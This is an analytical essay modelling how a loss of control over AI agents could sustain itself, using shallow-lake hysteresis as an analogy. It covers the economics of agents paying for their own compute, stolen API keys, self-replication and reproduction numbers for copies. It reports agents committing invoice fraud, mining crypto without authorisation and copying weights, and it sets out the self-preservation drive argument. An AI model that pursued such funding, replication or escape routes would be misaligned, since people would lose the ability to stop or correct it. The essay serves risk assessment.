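# Self-reinforcing feedbacks that could make AI loss of control self-sustaining

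## What makes a changed state sustain itself

A self-reinforcing feedback is a process in which a state produces more of whatever sustains it. Scientists have described such feedbacks in lakes, forests, epidemics and segregated neighbourhoods. In AI safety, the idea is applied to loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer stop or correct an AI system whose actions they do not want. Some losses of control would probably be short because someone would notice and find a way to shut the system down. But an AI system that earned money, copied itself or falsified the records people use to find it would make itself harder to remove, and it might keep running long after the original cause of the loss of control was gone.

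Rain washes phosphorus from fertiliser off farmland and into a lake, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and sink, the bacteria that break them down use up the oxygen in the deep water. While that water holds oxygen, iron in the sediment binds phosphorus and keeps it on the bottom. Without oxygen, the iron dissolves and releases the phosphorus into the water, where it feeds more algae. If the lake has taken in enough fertiliser, the algae might still bloom the summer after farmers stop using it. The sediment is a store, meaning something a system has built up and can draw on after the original cause stops.

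*The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) describes another loop. Murky water keeps light from reaching the bottom of a lake, so the underwater plants die. The water fleas that live among the plants and eat algae disappear too, so more algae grow and keep the water murky.

### The lake equation

Economists and ecologists compress all this into one line, which Mäler and colleagues write as

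dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae and the water, and the left-hand side is how fast that amount changes. The term a is the rate at which phosphorus arrives from farms and sewers. The term bx is the rate at which it flows out of the lake or settles to the bottom, which rises in proportion to x. The last term is recycling from the sediment. It is close to zero when x is small, rises steeply at intermediate values, and levels off near 1 because the sediment can release only so much at a time.

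The parameter b is the removal rate multiplied by the phosphorus level at which recycling runs at half its maximum, divided by the maximum recycling rate. A b of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60 per cent of the phosphorus leaves each year. A small b describes a lake whose sediment can return a lot of phosphorus compared with what the lake can remove.

With b at 0.6, the value that Mäler and colleagues use, the phosphorus level x rises gradually as the input a is slowly increased. When a reaches 0.1021, x is about 0.41. Any further input leaves the lake with no stable clear state, and x climbs by itself to about 1.02. If the input is then lowered, the water is still murky at 0.095. The lake clears only when a falls below about 0.0897 (the paper gives 0.0898), at which point x drops from 0.79 to 0.24. People therefore have to cut the input to about 12 per cent below the level that turned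 the lake murky. This is hysteresis, in which undoing a change takes a larger reversal of the cause than the change itself took. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, a review of such shifts across many fields, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) trace the term to the study of magnetised iron.

Between those two inputs, the lake can settle into either of two states, depending on its past. At an input of 0.1, it can rest at x = 1/3 or x = 1, and x = 1/2 is the dividing line. A single storm can cause the same shift as a slow build-up if it washes in enough phosphorus to lift x from 1/3 past 1/2. The lake will then continue to 1, even if the ordinary yearly input never changes.

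With b at 0.45, the lake again turns murky, this time at an input of 0.0537, where x jumps from about 0.26 to 1.83. But reversing the change would require an input of about −0.053, and input can't be negative. Stopping all the input lowers x, the phosphorus in the water, by only 13 per cent, to 1.60, so the lake stays murky.

The dividing line between the two kinds of lake is b = ½. With no outside input, a murky state can last only where recycling equals removal, which means x²/(1 + x²) = bx, or b = x/(1 + x²). The right-hand side has a maximum of ½, at x = 1. If b is above ½, removal exceeds recycling at every level, and the lake eventually clears once the input stops. Above about 0.65, the hysteresis also disappears. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, accordingly sort lakes into reversible, hysteretic and irreversible ones.

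In that vocabulary, "irreversible" means only that cutting the input alone will not restore the lake, though something else might. Mäler and colleagues mention changing the fish, which alters b. If a lake with b at 0.45 has turned and its input is held at 0.05, raising removal clears it once b passes about 0.553, which is 23 per cent more removal than before. Hysteresis applies to removal too, since at the same input a lake that started clear would have stayed clear at any b above 0.435.

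### What happened in real lakes

In *Eutrophication of aquatic ecosystems* (2005), Carpenter added the surrounding land to the model and tracked phosphorus separately in the soil, water and sediment. (Eutrophication is the overloading of water with nutrients.) He applied the model to Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where farmland covers nearly 80 per cent of the catchment. *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005), UW–Madison's account of the work, puts recovery at perhaps a thousand years under the best circumstances, mainly because decades of fertiliser have built up in the soil and most of it has yet to wash into the lake.

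A store can make a state last for centuries without any self-reinforcing feedback. Unlike the oxygen loop, phosphorus in soil does not produce more of itself. It drains away at a rate proportional to what is left. If 1 per cent washed out each year, half would remain after 69 years and over a third after a century. The delay is very long, but the store runs down without anyone intervening.

Carpenter's version also qualifies the bleak result for b = 0.45, because the one-line equation treats the sediment as inexhaustible. In the fuller model, if no phosphorus flows in, the total in the water and sediment can only fall, through outflow and permanent burial. Even an "irreversible" lake would therefore clear eventually, once the sediment had released its phosphorus. How much this matters in practice depends on how long that takes.

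Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands shows both the persistence of a changed state and how easily one can misread it. The lake covers 3,050 hectares and averages 1.5 metres deep. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) analyses more than thirty years of its monitoring data. In the early 1960s the water was clear, and meadows of stonewort, a large, plant-like alga, covered much of the bottom. The stoneworts vanished at the end of that decade, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the inflow of phosphorus fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1, and managers began flushing the lake with cleaner water each winter. The stoneworts returned only around 1990, by which time phosphorus was below 0.10 milligrams per litre.

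In Lake Veluwe, phosphorus and algae both fell promptly after 1979, to roughly a quarter of their peaks, and the flushing helped keep phosphorus released from the sediment a minor factor. The water stayed murky because years of pollution had left a layer of loose material on the bottom, with no plants to hold it down. Wind stirred it up, and so did bream, fish that root about in the sediment for food. Between 1993 and 1998 commercial fishing reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts then spread into deeper water, zebra mussels came back and filtered the water, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear.

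An analyst in 1980 could therefore have correctly predicted that the water would stay murky after the pollution ended, but been wrong about why. A campaign to lock up the phosphorus in the sediment would have targeted the wrong cause. Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone cannot formally demonstrate cause and effect, and several things changed in the same years, including a run of hard winters in the 1980s that may have set back the dominant algae.

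Some researchers doubt that shallow lakes have two states. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) collected 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States. They reasoned that if lakes sit in one of two states, averaging several years of data should make the two groups more distinct, and a single line relating nutrients to algae should fit no better than it did for one year. Simulated lakes with two states followed this pattern, but the real lakes did not. In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in single years and 83 per cent in five-year averages, and no second group appeared. Davidson and colleagues accept that algae and plants each promote their own success in the short run, but think these effects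 even out over several years. They also think that old fish, buried seeds and changed sediment slow recovery without holding the lake in a separate state.

This is strong evidence against treating two stable states as the normal condition of shallow lakes. It is weaker evidence about Lake Veluwe, where algae declined as phosphorus fell and the problem was mud, so a test based on chlorophyll would have missed much of what happened. Krueger and colleagues still count shallow lakes among the best-documented candidates for having two states, but add that the effect depends on factors such as depth and water circulation. The equation's logic still holds. If recycling is strong enough relative to removal, the state outlasts its cause. But the strength of recycling has to be measured in each lake.

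### Carrying the model over to AI

The AI systems that matter most here are agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a computer or the internet. Each agent runs on a model whose weights are stored as a file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough compute, meaning suitable hardware and time to use it, can run the model.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be lasting. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 describes systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The second definition covers only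 losses of control that last, or at least look lasting, so it settles in advance whether they persist. The plainer definition used at the start, that people can no longer stop or correct the system, leaves open how long the condition lasts.

Barrett and colleagues also relay a distinction between active loss of control, where the AI system undermines the people in charge, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Oversight here covers the logs, monitors, tests and human reviews through which people learn what AI systems do and correct them. Either kind of loss could involve a feedback. In passive loss, as people hand over more work, fewer of them remain able to take it back.

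For agents running outside human control, the terms of the equation carry over roughly like this:

| Term | In the lake | In a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Level (x) | Phosphorus in the water | Agents running outside human control, counted in copies or in compute |
| Outside input (a) | Fertiliser and sewage | A developer that keeps launching and training models, some of which end up outside control |
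| Removal (bx) | Outflow and settling | People finding agents and shutting them down, companies closing their accounts |
| Recycling | Phosphorus released from the sediment | What the agents add by themselves: compute they pay for, further copies, weaker oversight |
| Store | The sediment | Money, stolen weights, working passwords |

Treating the input as one developer is a simplification. Mäler and colleagues model two communities that share the lake, each weighing its own farming against its own enjoyment of clean water. With the values they assume, the best joint policy is a total input of 0.1, about 2 per cent short of the turning point. When each community decides separately, one possible outcome is a total of 0.2108, with the lake thoroughly murky. If they later agree to cooperate, returning to 0.1 is not enough to clear the lake, and they must first go below 0.0898. Several AI developers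 sharing a risk could be in a similar position, each with too little reason to cut its own contribution, though this is an analogy that nobody has quantified.

Three questions pick out what to look for in any proposed feedback:

1. Does the state produce more of what sustains it?
2. Does it continue when its original cause stops?
3. Does removing it get harder as it grows?

The lakes show that the answers can differ. Phosphorus in farm soil keeps polluting for generations after the spreading stops, but it doesn't produce more phosphorus. A lake with b at 0.6 feeds its own algae and stays murky after a small cut in pollution, but it clears if the pollution ends completely. With b at 0.45, a lake feeds its own algae and stays murky even with no pollution, at least until the phosphorus in its sediment runs down.

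An AI agent with a stolen bank balance and no income could run for a long time, but it stops when the money is gone. An agent that earns more than it spends can keep running without help from the developer that launched it. Copying sustains itself if the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy causes before it is removed, is above 1.

The question about removal goes beyond the lake equation, which holds b fixed, so that each unit of phosphorus leaves at the same rate however much of it there is. For AI systems, b might fall as x rises, for instance if a larger population of agents could interfere with the monitors looking for them. A fairly small fall can make a temporary state persist. If b starts at 0.6, where ending the input always clears the lake, but drops 18 per cent to 0.49 by the time x reaches 1, recycling at that point is 0.5, slightly more than removal,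 and the state continues with no outside input.

There are also balancing feedbacks, in which growth triggers something that reduces it. More agents mean more suspicious payments, more network traffic and more victims. If larger populations are more likely to be detected, b rises with x and the population may stall at a low level. Whether the reinforcing or the balancing effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the size of the population.

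A state that has lasted a long time may still be reversible. In 1985 Lake Veluwe had been murky for well over a decade, and six years of reduced pollution had not cleared it. Nobody had yet removed the bream on a large scale, and when people did, the lake cleared within a few years. An observer can't distinguish a state that nobody can reverse from one that nobody has tried to reverse without knowing which measures people have taken. A claim that a loss of control would be permanent should therefore specify which measures the loss of control would survive, such as the developer halting its launches, banks freezing the accounts, or data centres cutting the power. Graded scales of severity need the same information, because a disruption that a country could bear for a week is more serious if it lasts a year.

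### Why an agent might try to stay running

In AI, recycling requires agents that gather money or compute, or make copies of themselves. One reason they might do so is that someone tells them to. For example, a criminal could ask for an agent that pays its own bills and stays online.

The more famous reason does not depend on such a person. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because doing so would help it achieve that goal, unless its designers took care to prevent it. Even a chess-playing robot with no fear of death and no greed would have reason to stay switched on and gain computing power, since both would help it win more games.

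In a simplified example, shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves nine others possible, and an agent's goal ranks all ten in random order. The shutdown outcome then has a one in ten chance of ranking first. With ninety-nine other outcomes, the chance would be one in a hundred.

The main objection is to the word "random". Developers train models towards particular behaviour, which can include stopping when told, so a count of all possible goals is a poor guide to the ones that training produces. The argument also assumes an agent that looks far ahead and picks whatever best serves a fixed aim. Rohin Shah challenged this assumption in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, arguing that any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, can be described as maximising something, so the description alone does not predict power-seeking. A system that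 finishes a short task and weighs nothing beyond it has little reason to acquire money.

That objection seems right but limited. It means that Omohundro's argument cannot establish how a given model will behave, which has to be learned by testing actual models. The objection is less reassuring about agents assigned long, open-ended work, because money and uptime are useful for the work itself, without any assumption about random goals. It also has no bearing on the case of the criminal, because a feedback through money works the same way whether the agent wants the money for its own purposes or is following instructions.

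### Where the lake comparison is weak

Lake sediment releases phosphorus when the oxygen runs out, whether or not anyone is trying to clean the lake. An AI agent, by contrast, may be able to respond to attempts to restore control. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* (named after Nancy Leveson's book on safety engineering), whose author modelled these risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this as central to the problem. AI can "act back" on the monitoring of a deployment, on the company's leadership, and on the regulators and courts above the company. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a breach at one or more of these levels followed by escalation, and gives little space to a single decisive moment. In the terms of the equation, x can change a and b. The lake equation leaves this effect out, so it will understate the danger wherever the effect is real.

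People also plan, and the same essay lists ways AI could strengthen oversight, such as by helping investigators trace which system did what. The lake equation leaves out both sides' ability to adapt.

Another difference, which makes the lake too optimistic a comparison, is that a lake cannot make phosphorus. Once the inflow stops, the total in the water and sediment can only go down, which is why even the worst lake recovers eventually. An agent with customers or victims can keep accumulating money after its developer has shut down all of the developer's own machines, because the income comes from the rest of the economy. Copying a file of weights also doesn't use up the original.

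Lakes have decades of monitoring records, and ecologists have experimented on whole lakes. Krueger and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers stopped adding nutrients once warning signs crossed a preset limit, and a developing algal bloom reversed. The same review reports that warning signs were often present in five well-documented natural lake shifts, sometimes years ahead, but agreed poorly with one another. It also cautions that reducing a complicated social or ecological system to a few variables can leave out the dynamics that determine what kind of shift it is. The evidence for AI is weaker than for any of these lakes, because no one has measured how much more money, copying or weakened oversight a given number of uncontrolled agents would produce.

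A small error in b can change the conclusion about whether a lake will recover. Suppose one lake has a b of 0.51 and another 0.49. They turn murky at similar inputs, 0.070 and 0.065, so people watching the inputs rise would see little difference between them. But the first clears again if people cut the input by 86 per cent, while the second stays murky however much they cut. Mäler and colleagues remark that estimates of these quantities vary considerably even between lakes that scientists have studied, so an error of 4 per cent in b would not be unusual. For AI agents, people could therefore learn little about whether a changed state is permanent from an estimate of removal and recycling, unless it showed a wide gap between the two.

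## Checking whether AI agents could pay for their own computing

Earning or stealing money is the most direct way for agents outside human control to keep themselves running. They can spend the money on compute to run more agents, which then earn or steal more. The loop sustains itself if each machine brings in enough to pay for its replacement before someone takes the machine away.

An assessor has to estimate what a machine earns per day, what it costs to run, what it costs to add another, and what share of their machines the agents lose each day as providers close accounts, banks block payments or police seize hardware. The population persists if

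(income − cost) ÷ price of one more machine > share of machines lost per day

The left-hand side is the fastest rate at which agents can add machines using their own surplus. It corresponds to recycling in the lake, and the right-hand side corresponds to removal.

Suppose a machine earns $600 a day and costs $480 a day to run, and adding another costs $3,360. Those costs would fit a rented machine with eight AI chips at $2.50 per chip per hour, from a provider who wants a week's rent in advance. Each machine's surplus of $120 a day lets the agents add 3.6 per cent more machines daily. The number of machines grows only if they last more than 28 days on average, because a machine takes 28 days to earn enough surplus for a replacement. If machines last 40 days, their number doubles about every 65 days, and if they last 20, it halves about every seven weeks.

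The surplus is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in income changes the answer. If income is 10 per cent lower, at $540, the surplus halves and a machine has to last 56 days. If income is 20 per cent lower, there is no surplus, so no lifetime is long enough.

Cheaper compute speeds up the agents' growth only if their income falls by a smaller proportion than their rents. When adding a machine means paying several days' rent in advance, the daily growth rate is the profit margin over running costs divided by the number of days, here 25 per cent divided by 7, or about 3.6 per cent. If rents and income both halve, that rate stays the same. Income may well fall along with rents, because legal businesses can run the same models, and competition among them pushes the price of the work towards the cost of the compute. Agents in hiding would have to compete with those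 businesses while paying retail rents and losing machines.

The terms for adding a machine can greatly affect how long it has to last. If providers required a month's rent of $14,400 in advance, growth would fall to 0.8 per cent a day and a machine would have to last 120 days. If the agents had to buy the machine for, say, $240,000 and pay $30 a day for electricity, it would have to last about 421 days.

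Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe two conditions. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, which they list as running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A line of agents persists when it starts new copies faster than others take them down. The condition above combines the two, because agents cannot keep starting copies faster than their surplus pays for them. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent with only one host stops when the host's owner switches it off, however much money the agent has.

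They expect early versions to send part of the surplus to whoever launched them, because that gives developers a reason to build one. These payments slow the loop. If the developer in the example took half the surplus, a machine would again have to last 56 days.

### METR's estimates from 2024

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis in 2024 of whether rogue agents could multiply to a large scale. It found no decisive financial barrier. METR estimated that agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a supplier or manager to get a company to pay the wrong account. It didn't think hardware would stop them either, since they could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards. However, its staff disagreed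 over whether agents would reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip then standard for AI work.

At $2.50 an hour, 10,000 such chips cost $219 million a year to rent. The low end of "hundreds of millions" would roughly cover that, leaving nothing for growth or for replacing lost machines. But the 5 per cent market share is an assumption, and agents would have to win it from criminals who can also use AI. The size of the market also limits how much agents can earn. Once they compete with each other for the same victims, each extra machine brings in less, which is a balancing feedback.

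Since then, buying compute without a human identity has become easier. Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for model access and servers, and payment systems through which software can pay other software. Several groups have also given agents real money and measured how much they earned. The 2026 results suggest that earning an income is harder for agents than getting hold of hardware, which could reasonably have seemed the main obstacle in 2024.

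### Servers that rent their own successors

The closest thing to a working version of the loop doesn't use a language model. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a program that runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. A person sets up only the first server. Every twelve hours, the program follows fixed rules to decide whether to renew its lease, rent a server for a copy of itself, or send its remaining money to a server with more money before its own lease runs out.

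They ran the real code against a private copy of the Bitcoin network and a stand-in for the marketplace that sells the servers, with each simulated day taking about 22 seconds. They gave the first server €10,000 and no income, and charged the marketplace's actual price of €98 per server for 30 days. The first server grew into a fleet of 33 within 25 days. The money then ran out, and the last server expired on day 153. Together, the servers ran for 3,061 server-days, which is what €10,000 buys at €3.27 per server per day.

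In a second run, with income, the fleet kept going for 510 days, mostly at between 40 and 80 servers, with 268 births and 190 deaths. It stopped only because the computer hosting the simulation crashed. But Dogariu and Pouwelse invented the income. They set it at ten times the rent, partly because their private Bitcoin network was losing about half of the payments, so the servers received about five times what they needed. At that income, the condition allows growth of up to 13 per cent a day. The fleet grew by about 7 per cent a day on its way to 70 servers, probably because the rules make a typical server keep 90 days' rent in reserve before it pays for a copy.

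Those reserves varied between servers, and each copy inherited its parent's setting with a small random change. In the later part of the run, servers with smaller reserves reproduced about 50 per cent faster while income was coming in, and servers with larger reserves died at least as often when it paused. A fleet that starts with large reserves might therefore shift towards smaller ones, though Dogariu and Pouwelse suspect that longer pauses in income would have favoured larger reserves.

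Renting, paying and copying therefore work in simulation without anyone making the decisions. Customers might not pay the fleet's prices, though. Its storage costs €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial rate, because it rents servers at retail. Its customers would have to be people who value files that nobody can take down. The fleet also depends on one marketplace, and every server installs whatever code appears in one online repository, so whoever controls either could stop the fleet however much money it had.

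### What agents have earned

AI agents do well in business simulations. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515, growing its money by about 0.9 per cent a day. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), which simulates a company, the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 turned $1 million into $12.6 million.

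These final balances overstate how well an agent would do if it had to fund itself. The winning *CEO-Bench* run spent heavily before it earned anything back. *AhaBench* (2026) includes a vending test in which one model ended the year $495 ahead on average, although its profit to date, averaged over the whole year, was slightly negative. An agent with little money and no credit could go broke before its earnings covered its spending.

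AI agents have done far worse with real customers. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The founders of an AI-run shop in the same city told Good Morning America that it had taken in $2,000 by spring 2026, against rent of about $7,500 a month and $15,000 of stock. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

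An agent trying to survive online could avoid the rent and stock that shops have to pay for. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is closer to that case. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses at the end of November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and no human help, and that the rules banned cold outreach. All fifteen lost money. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, worth $698 in total, and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini made the other sale and lost $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89. It had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026).

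In a longer test, a developer in Poland gave an agent a month, a server, a wallet with 21.5 USDC (a cryptocurrency worth a dollar a unit) and instructions to pay for itself. The developer's funding proposal on Manifund, *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, reports earnings of $1.11 and a server cost of about $10 a day, so the server cost about 270 times what the agent earned over the month. (The proposal gives the figure as 125 times, which doesn't fit its own numbers.) The agent was competent, but hardly anyone wanted to pay it. It made 50 submissions for advertised rewards, had none rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people.

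The same developer counted the listings on x402, a payment network through which agents can buy from one another. In August 2026 there were 15,155, with total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service made 68 per cent of those sales. If one group of agents had made all the others, it could have paid for 34 servers at $10 a day, but not for one of the $480-a-day machines in the earlier example.

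Running costs vary a lot with the model. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven agents, each with $300 and a computer, spent 72 hours trying to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on other things, or about $150 a day per agent. Qu and colleagues cite a cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 in a week. Nobody has shown that MiniMax M2.5 could do the same, but if it could, it would just about cover its running costs of about $170 a week.

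To apply the persistence condition to these cases, we assume that adding a machine costs the blog agent as much as a week of operation.

| Case | Income per day | Running cost per day | Growth per day | Time a machine must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | $600 | $480 | 3.6% | 28 days |
| Server fleet with invented income | about €16 | €3.27 | up to 13% | 7.5 days |
| Blog agent on a $1-an-hour model | $29 | $24 | 2.7% | 37 days |
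| Agent seeking rewards in Poland | $0.04 | $10 | none | no lifetime is enough |
| Seven business agents, each | $0 | $150 | none | no lifetime is enough |

Only two of the positive rows are based on more than assumed prices. One uses invented income, and the other uses a single week of unaudited earnings.

Most of these tests also kept to legal business, whereas METR's estimate was about fraud. In the Bottleneck trial, however, one agent running on Qwen 3.8 turned to fraud after email providers blocked its advertising. It sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices at once, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. Just under 4 per cent of the total would have covered an average agent's costs for the three days. A payment company would presumably have closed the account before long, but an agent that could keep opening new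 accounts might break even on crude fraud well before it could run an honest business.

### Do running costs keep agents on a leash?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked devices. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports an objection from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Lee argued that such a swarm would have costs that ordinary botnets do not, because it needs models and compute. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Hijacked devices cost their controller almost nothing, so an ordinary botnet can sit idle for years. By Lee's argument, a company selling access to a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, while attackers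 using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, still have to pay for hardware.

The tests support Lee, since agents that can't cover their costs run out of money and stop. The obvious way for an agent to avoid this limit is to make someone else pay for its computing.

This happened to METR itself (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers found a researcher's web application with a broken login, asked the agent running on it for its API key (a password that gives software access to a model at the owner's expense), and used the key for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, or $28,600 a day. Bottleneck Labs' agents each used about $133 of model access a day, so the key could have kept over 200 of them running.

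Nobody noticed the theft for so long because METR was used to heavy usage and strange errors, and because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill and had no spending limit. Most victims would see a bill. As far as anyone knows, the thieves were people, and they lost all their access at once when METR revoked the key. Agents using stolen keys would have running costs close to zero, but each time a key was revoked they would lose all the access it provided. To persist, they would have to find, on average, more than one replacement of similar size during the life of each key.

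Agents could also take over machines directly, though most home devices are too weak to run a capable model, and owners of powerful machines have reason to watch them. An agent might also divert compute from its own developer. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an Alibaba-affiliated team caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training.

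Cheaper models make an agent's money last longer, but agents can also stretch it by doing less. Almost every agent in the Bottleneck trial chose to sleep most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours straight. At that trial's average model cost, $1,000 pays for about a week of continuous running. An agent that woke for one hour a day could make it last six months, not counting the cost of a server. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent need only be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time.

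They also claim that control by cloud companies and governments can affect how common such agents are but cannot prevent them altogether. That seems too strong. Below the threshold in the persistence condition, a population dies out rather than settling at a low level. Anything that makes new machines more expensive or shortens their lives can therefore eliminate the agents entirely, unless they have a niche that the controls don't reach.

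### The three questions, and signs of a wrong answer

Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that AI agents do not earn enough from honest work to cover their own costs, let alone expand. Fraud and theft might bring in enough, but no one has published a measurement of an agent covering its costs with either.

Agents can still keep running after the original cause stops, for as long as their money lasts. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, which became famous as a crypto millionaire. At $150 a day, $1 million would keep an agent running for 18 years without further income.

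As a population of AI agents grows richer, it can spread over more providers and absorb the loss of some accounts, which would make it harder to remove. But it also becomes easier to notice, and it uses up the best opportunities first. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

If an assessor has overestimated the agents' income, the agents will disappear around the date when their starting money should have run out. Growth before that date is weak evidence that they can pay for their own computing. For example, Dogariu and Pouwelse's unfunded fleet had grown from one server to 33 by day 25 using only its starting money, and an observer that day might have wrongly concluded that it was paying for itself.

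If an assessor has underestimated a fleet's income, the fleet will use more server time than the estimate allows. The €10,000 fleet could buy 3,061 server-days, so if it had used 4,000, it would have to be getting money or servers from somewhere else. The same check works in a deliberate trial if the assessor counts every cost, including the model's, and the trial lasts longer than a machine takes to pay for its replacement. That takes 28 days in the opening example, but the fifteen businesses ran for just over three days.

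## Checking whether copies could spread faster than they are removed

An agent that cannot earn enough to pay for its own computing could still persist if it ran on hardware that somebody else paid for and started new copies before anyone found the old ones. No single copy would have to survive for long, because the population would persist as long as each copy left, on average, at least one successor.

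### What an agent has to copy

An agent consists of a model's weights and a much smaller set of files, which hold its instructions, its memory and the program connecting the model to its tools. The agent can copy both the weights and these files, or only the files.

A copy with its own weights doesn't depend on an AI company, so people have to find the machine it runs on to stop it. That machine must be powerful enough to run the model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s.

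Copying only the instructions and memory is much easier, because the new copy can send its queries to a model hosted elsewhere. The copy needs an account with the hosting company or a stolen key to someone else's account. But whoever controls the account can at once cut off every copy that uses it, as METR did to the thieves who had its key.

An agent might also get hardware without paying rent by breaking into machines, if it can find and exploit their security flaws. It can install the weights on a powerful machine, or just the small files on a weak one.

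An agent running on a closed model such as Claude would have to steal the model's weights from its developer's guarded servers before it could copy itself. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, they had them copy Qwen's weights instead of their own. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights. In some runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from the machine they were running on.

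According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in files that other people already hold. AISI also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Guarding a closed model's weights therefore keeps its level of hacking ability out of general circulation for only months.

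### The reproduction number

The reproduction number depends on how fast copies multiply and how long they last:

reproduction number = new copies started per day × average days before removal

A copy that starts an average of 0.2 new copies a day and lasts four days has a reproduction number of 0.8, so the population dies out. If it lasts six days, the number is 1.2 and the population grows. At that rate of copying, copies must last more than five days for the population to grow.

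If each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day and faces the same chance of removal every day, the population's daily growth rate is 0.2 minus the removal rate, which is one divided by the average life in days. With an average life of six days, the population grows 3.3 per cent a day and doubles about every 21 days. With an average life of four days, it halves about every 14 days, but a hundred copies would still make about 400 more before the last one disappeared, which could look like a successful outbreak for a while.

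A reproduction number below 1 doesn't guarantee an empty network, because new agents may keep escaping. If the number is 0.8, one agent escapes each day and each copy lasts four days, the population settles at about 20. Stopping the escapes would then empty the network, just as the lake that is murky only because fertiliser keeps arriving clears once the fertiliser stops. If the number is above 1, stopping the escapes is not enough, because the existing copies spread faster than they are removed.

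When there are few copies, chance can decide whether they spread. Even with a reproduction number of 1.2, the line descended from a single escaped copy has a five in six chance of dying out, because people may happen to remove the copy and its first few successors early. If 25 copies escape separately, the chance that all their lines die out is only about 1 per cent. One failed outbreak is therefore weak evidence that the reproduction number is below 1.

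The reproduction number doesn't show how fast the population grows, either. A copy that starts two new copies a day and lasts just over 14 hours also has a reproduction number of 1.2, but a population of such copies doubles about every two days.

### Why worms run out of targets

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of security flaws, and it has fewer targets left as owners patch those flaws and as more machines become infected. Its reproduction number is proportional to the share of machines it can still infect. If that number starts at 4, the worm stops growing once three-quarters of the machines are patched or already infected.

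Patching infected machines does more to stop a worm than cleaning alone. Suppose each infected machine initially infects an average of 1.2 others before it is cleaned. If people clean machines but leave them open to reinfection, the outbreak settles with a sixth of the machines infected at any time. If they also patch each machine as they clean it, the worm infects about 31 per cent of the machines before the outbreak ends.

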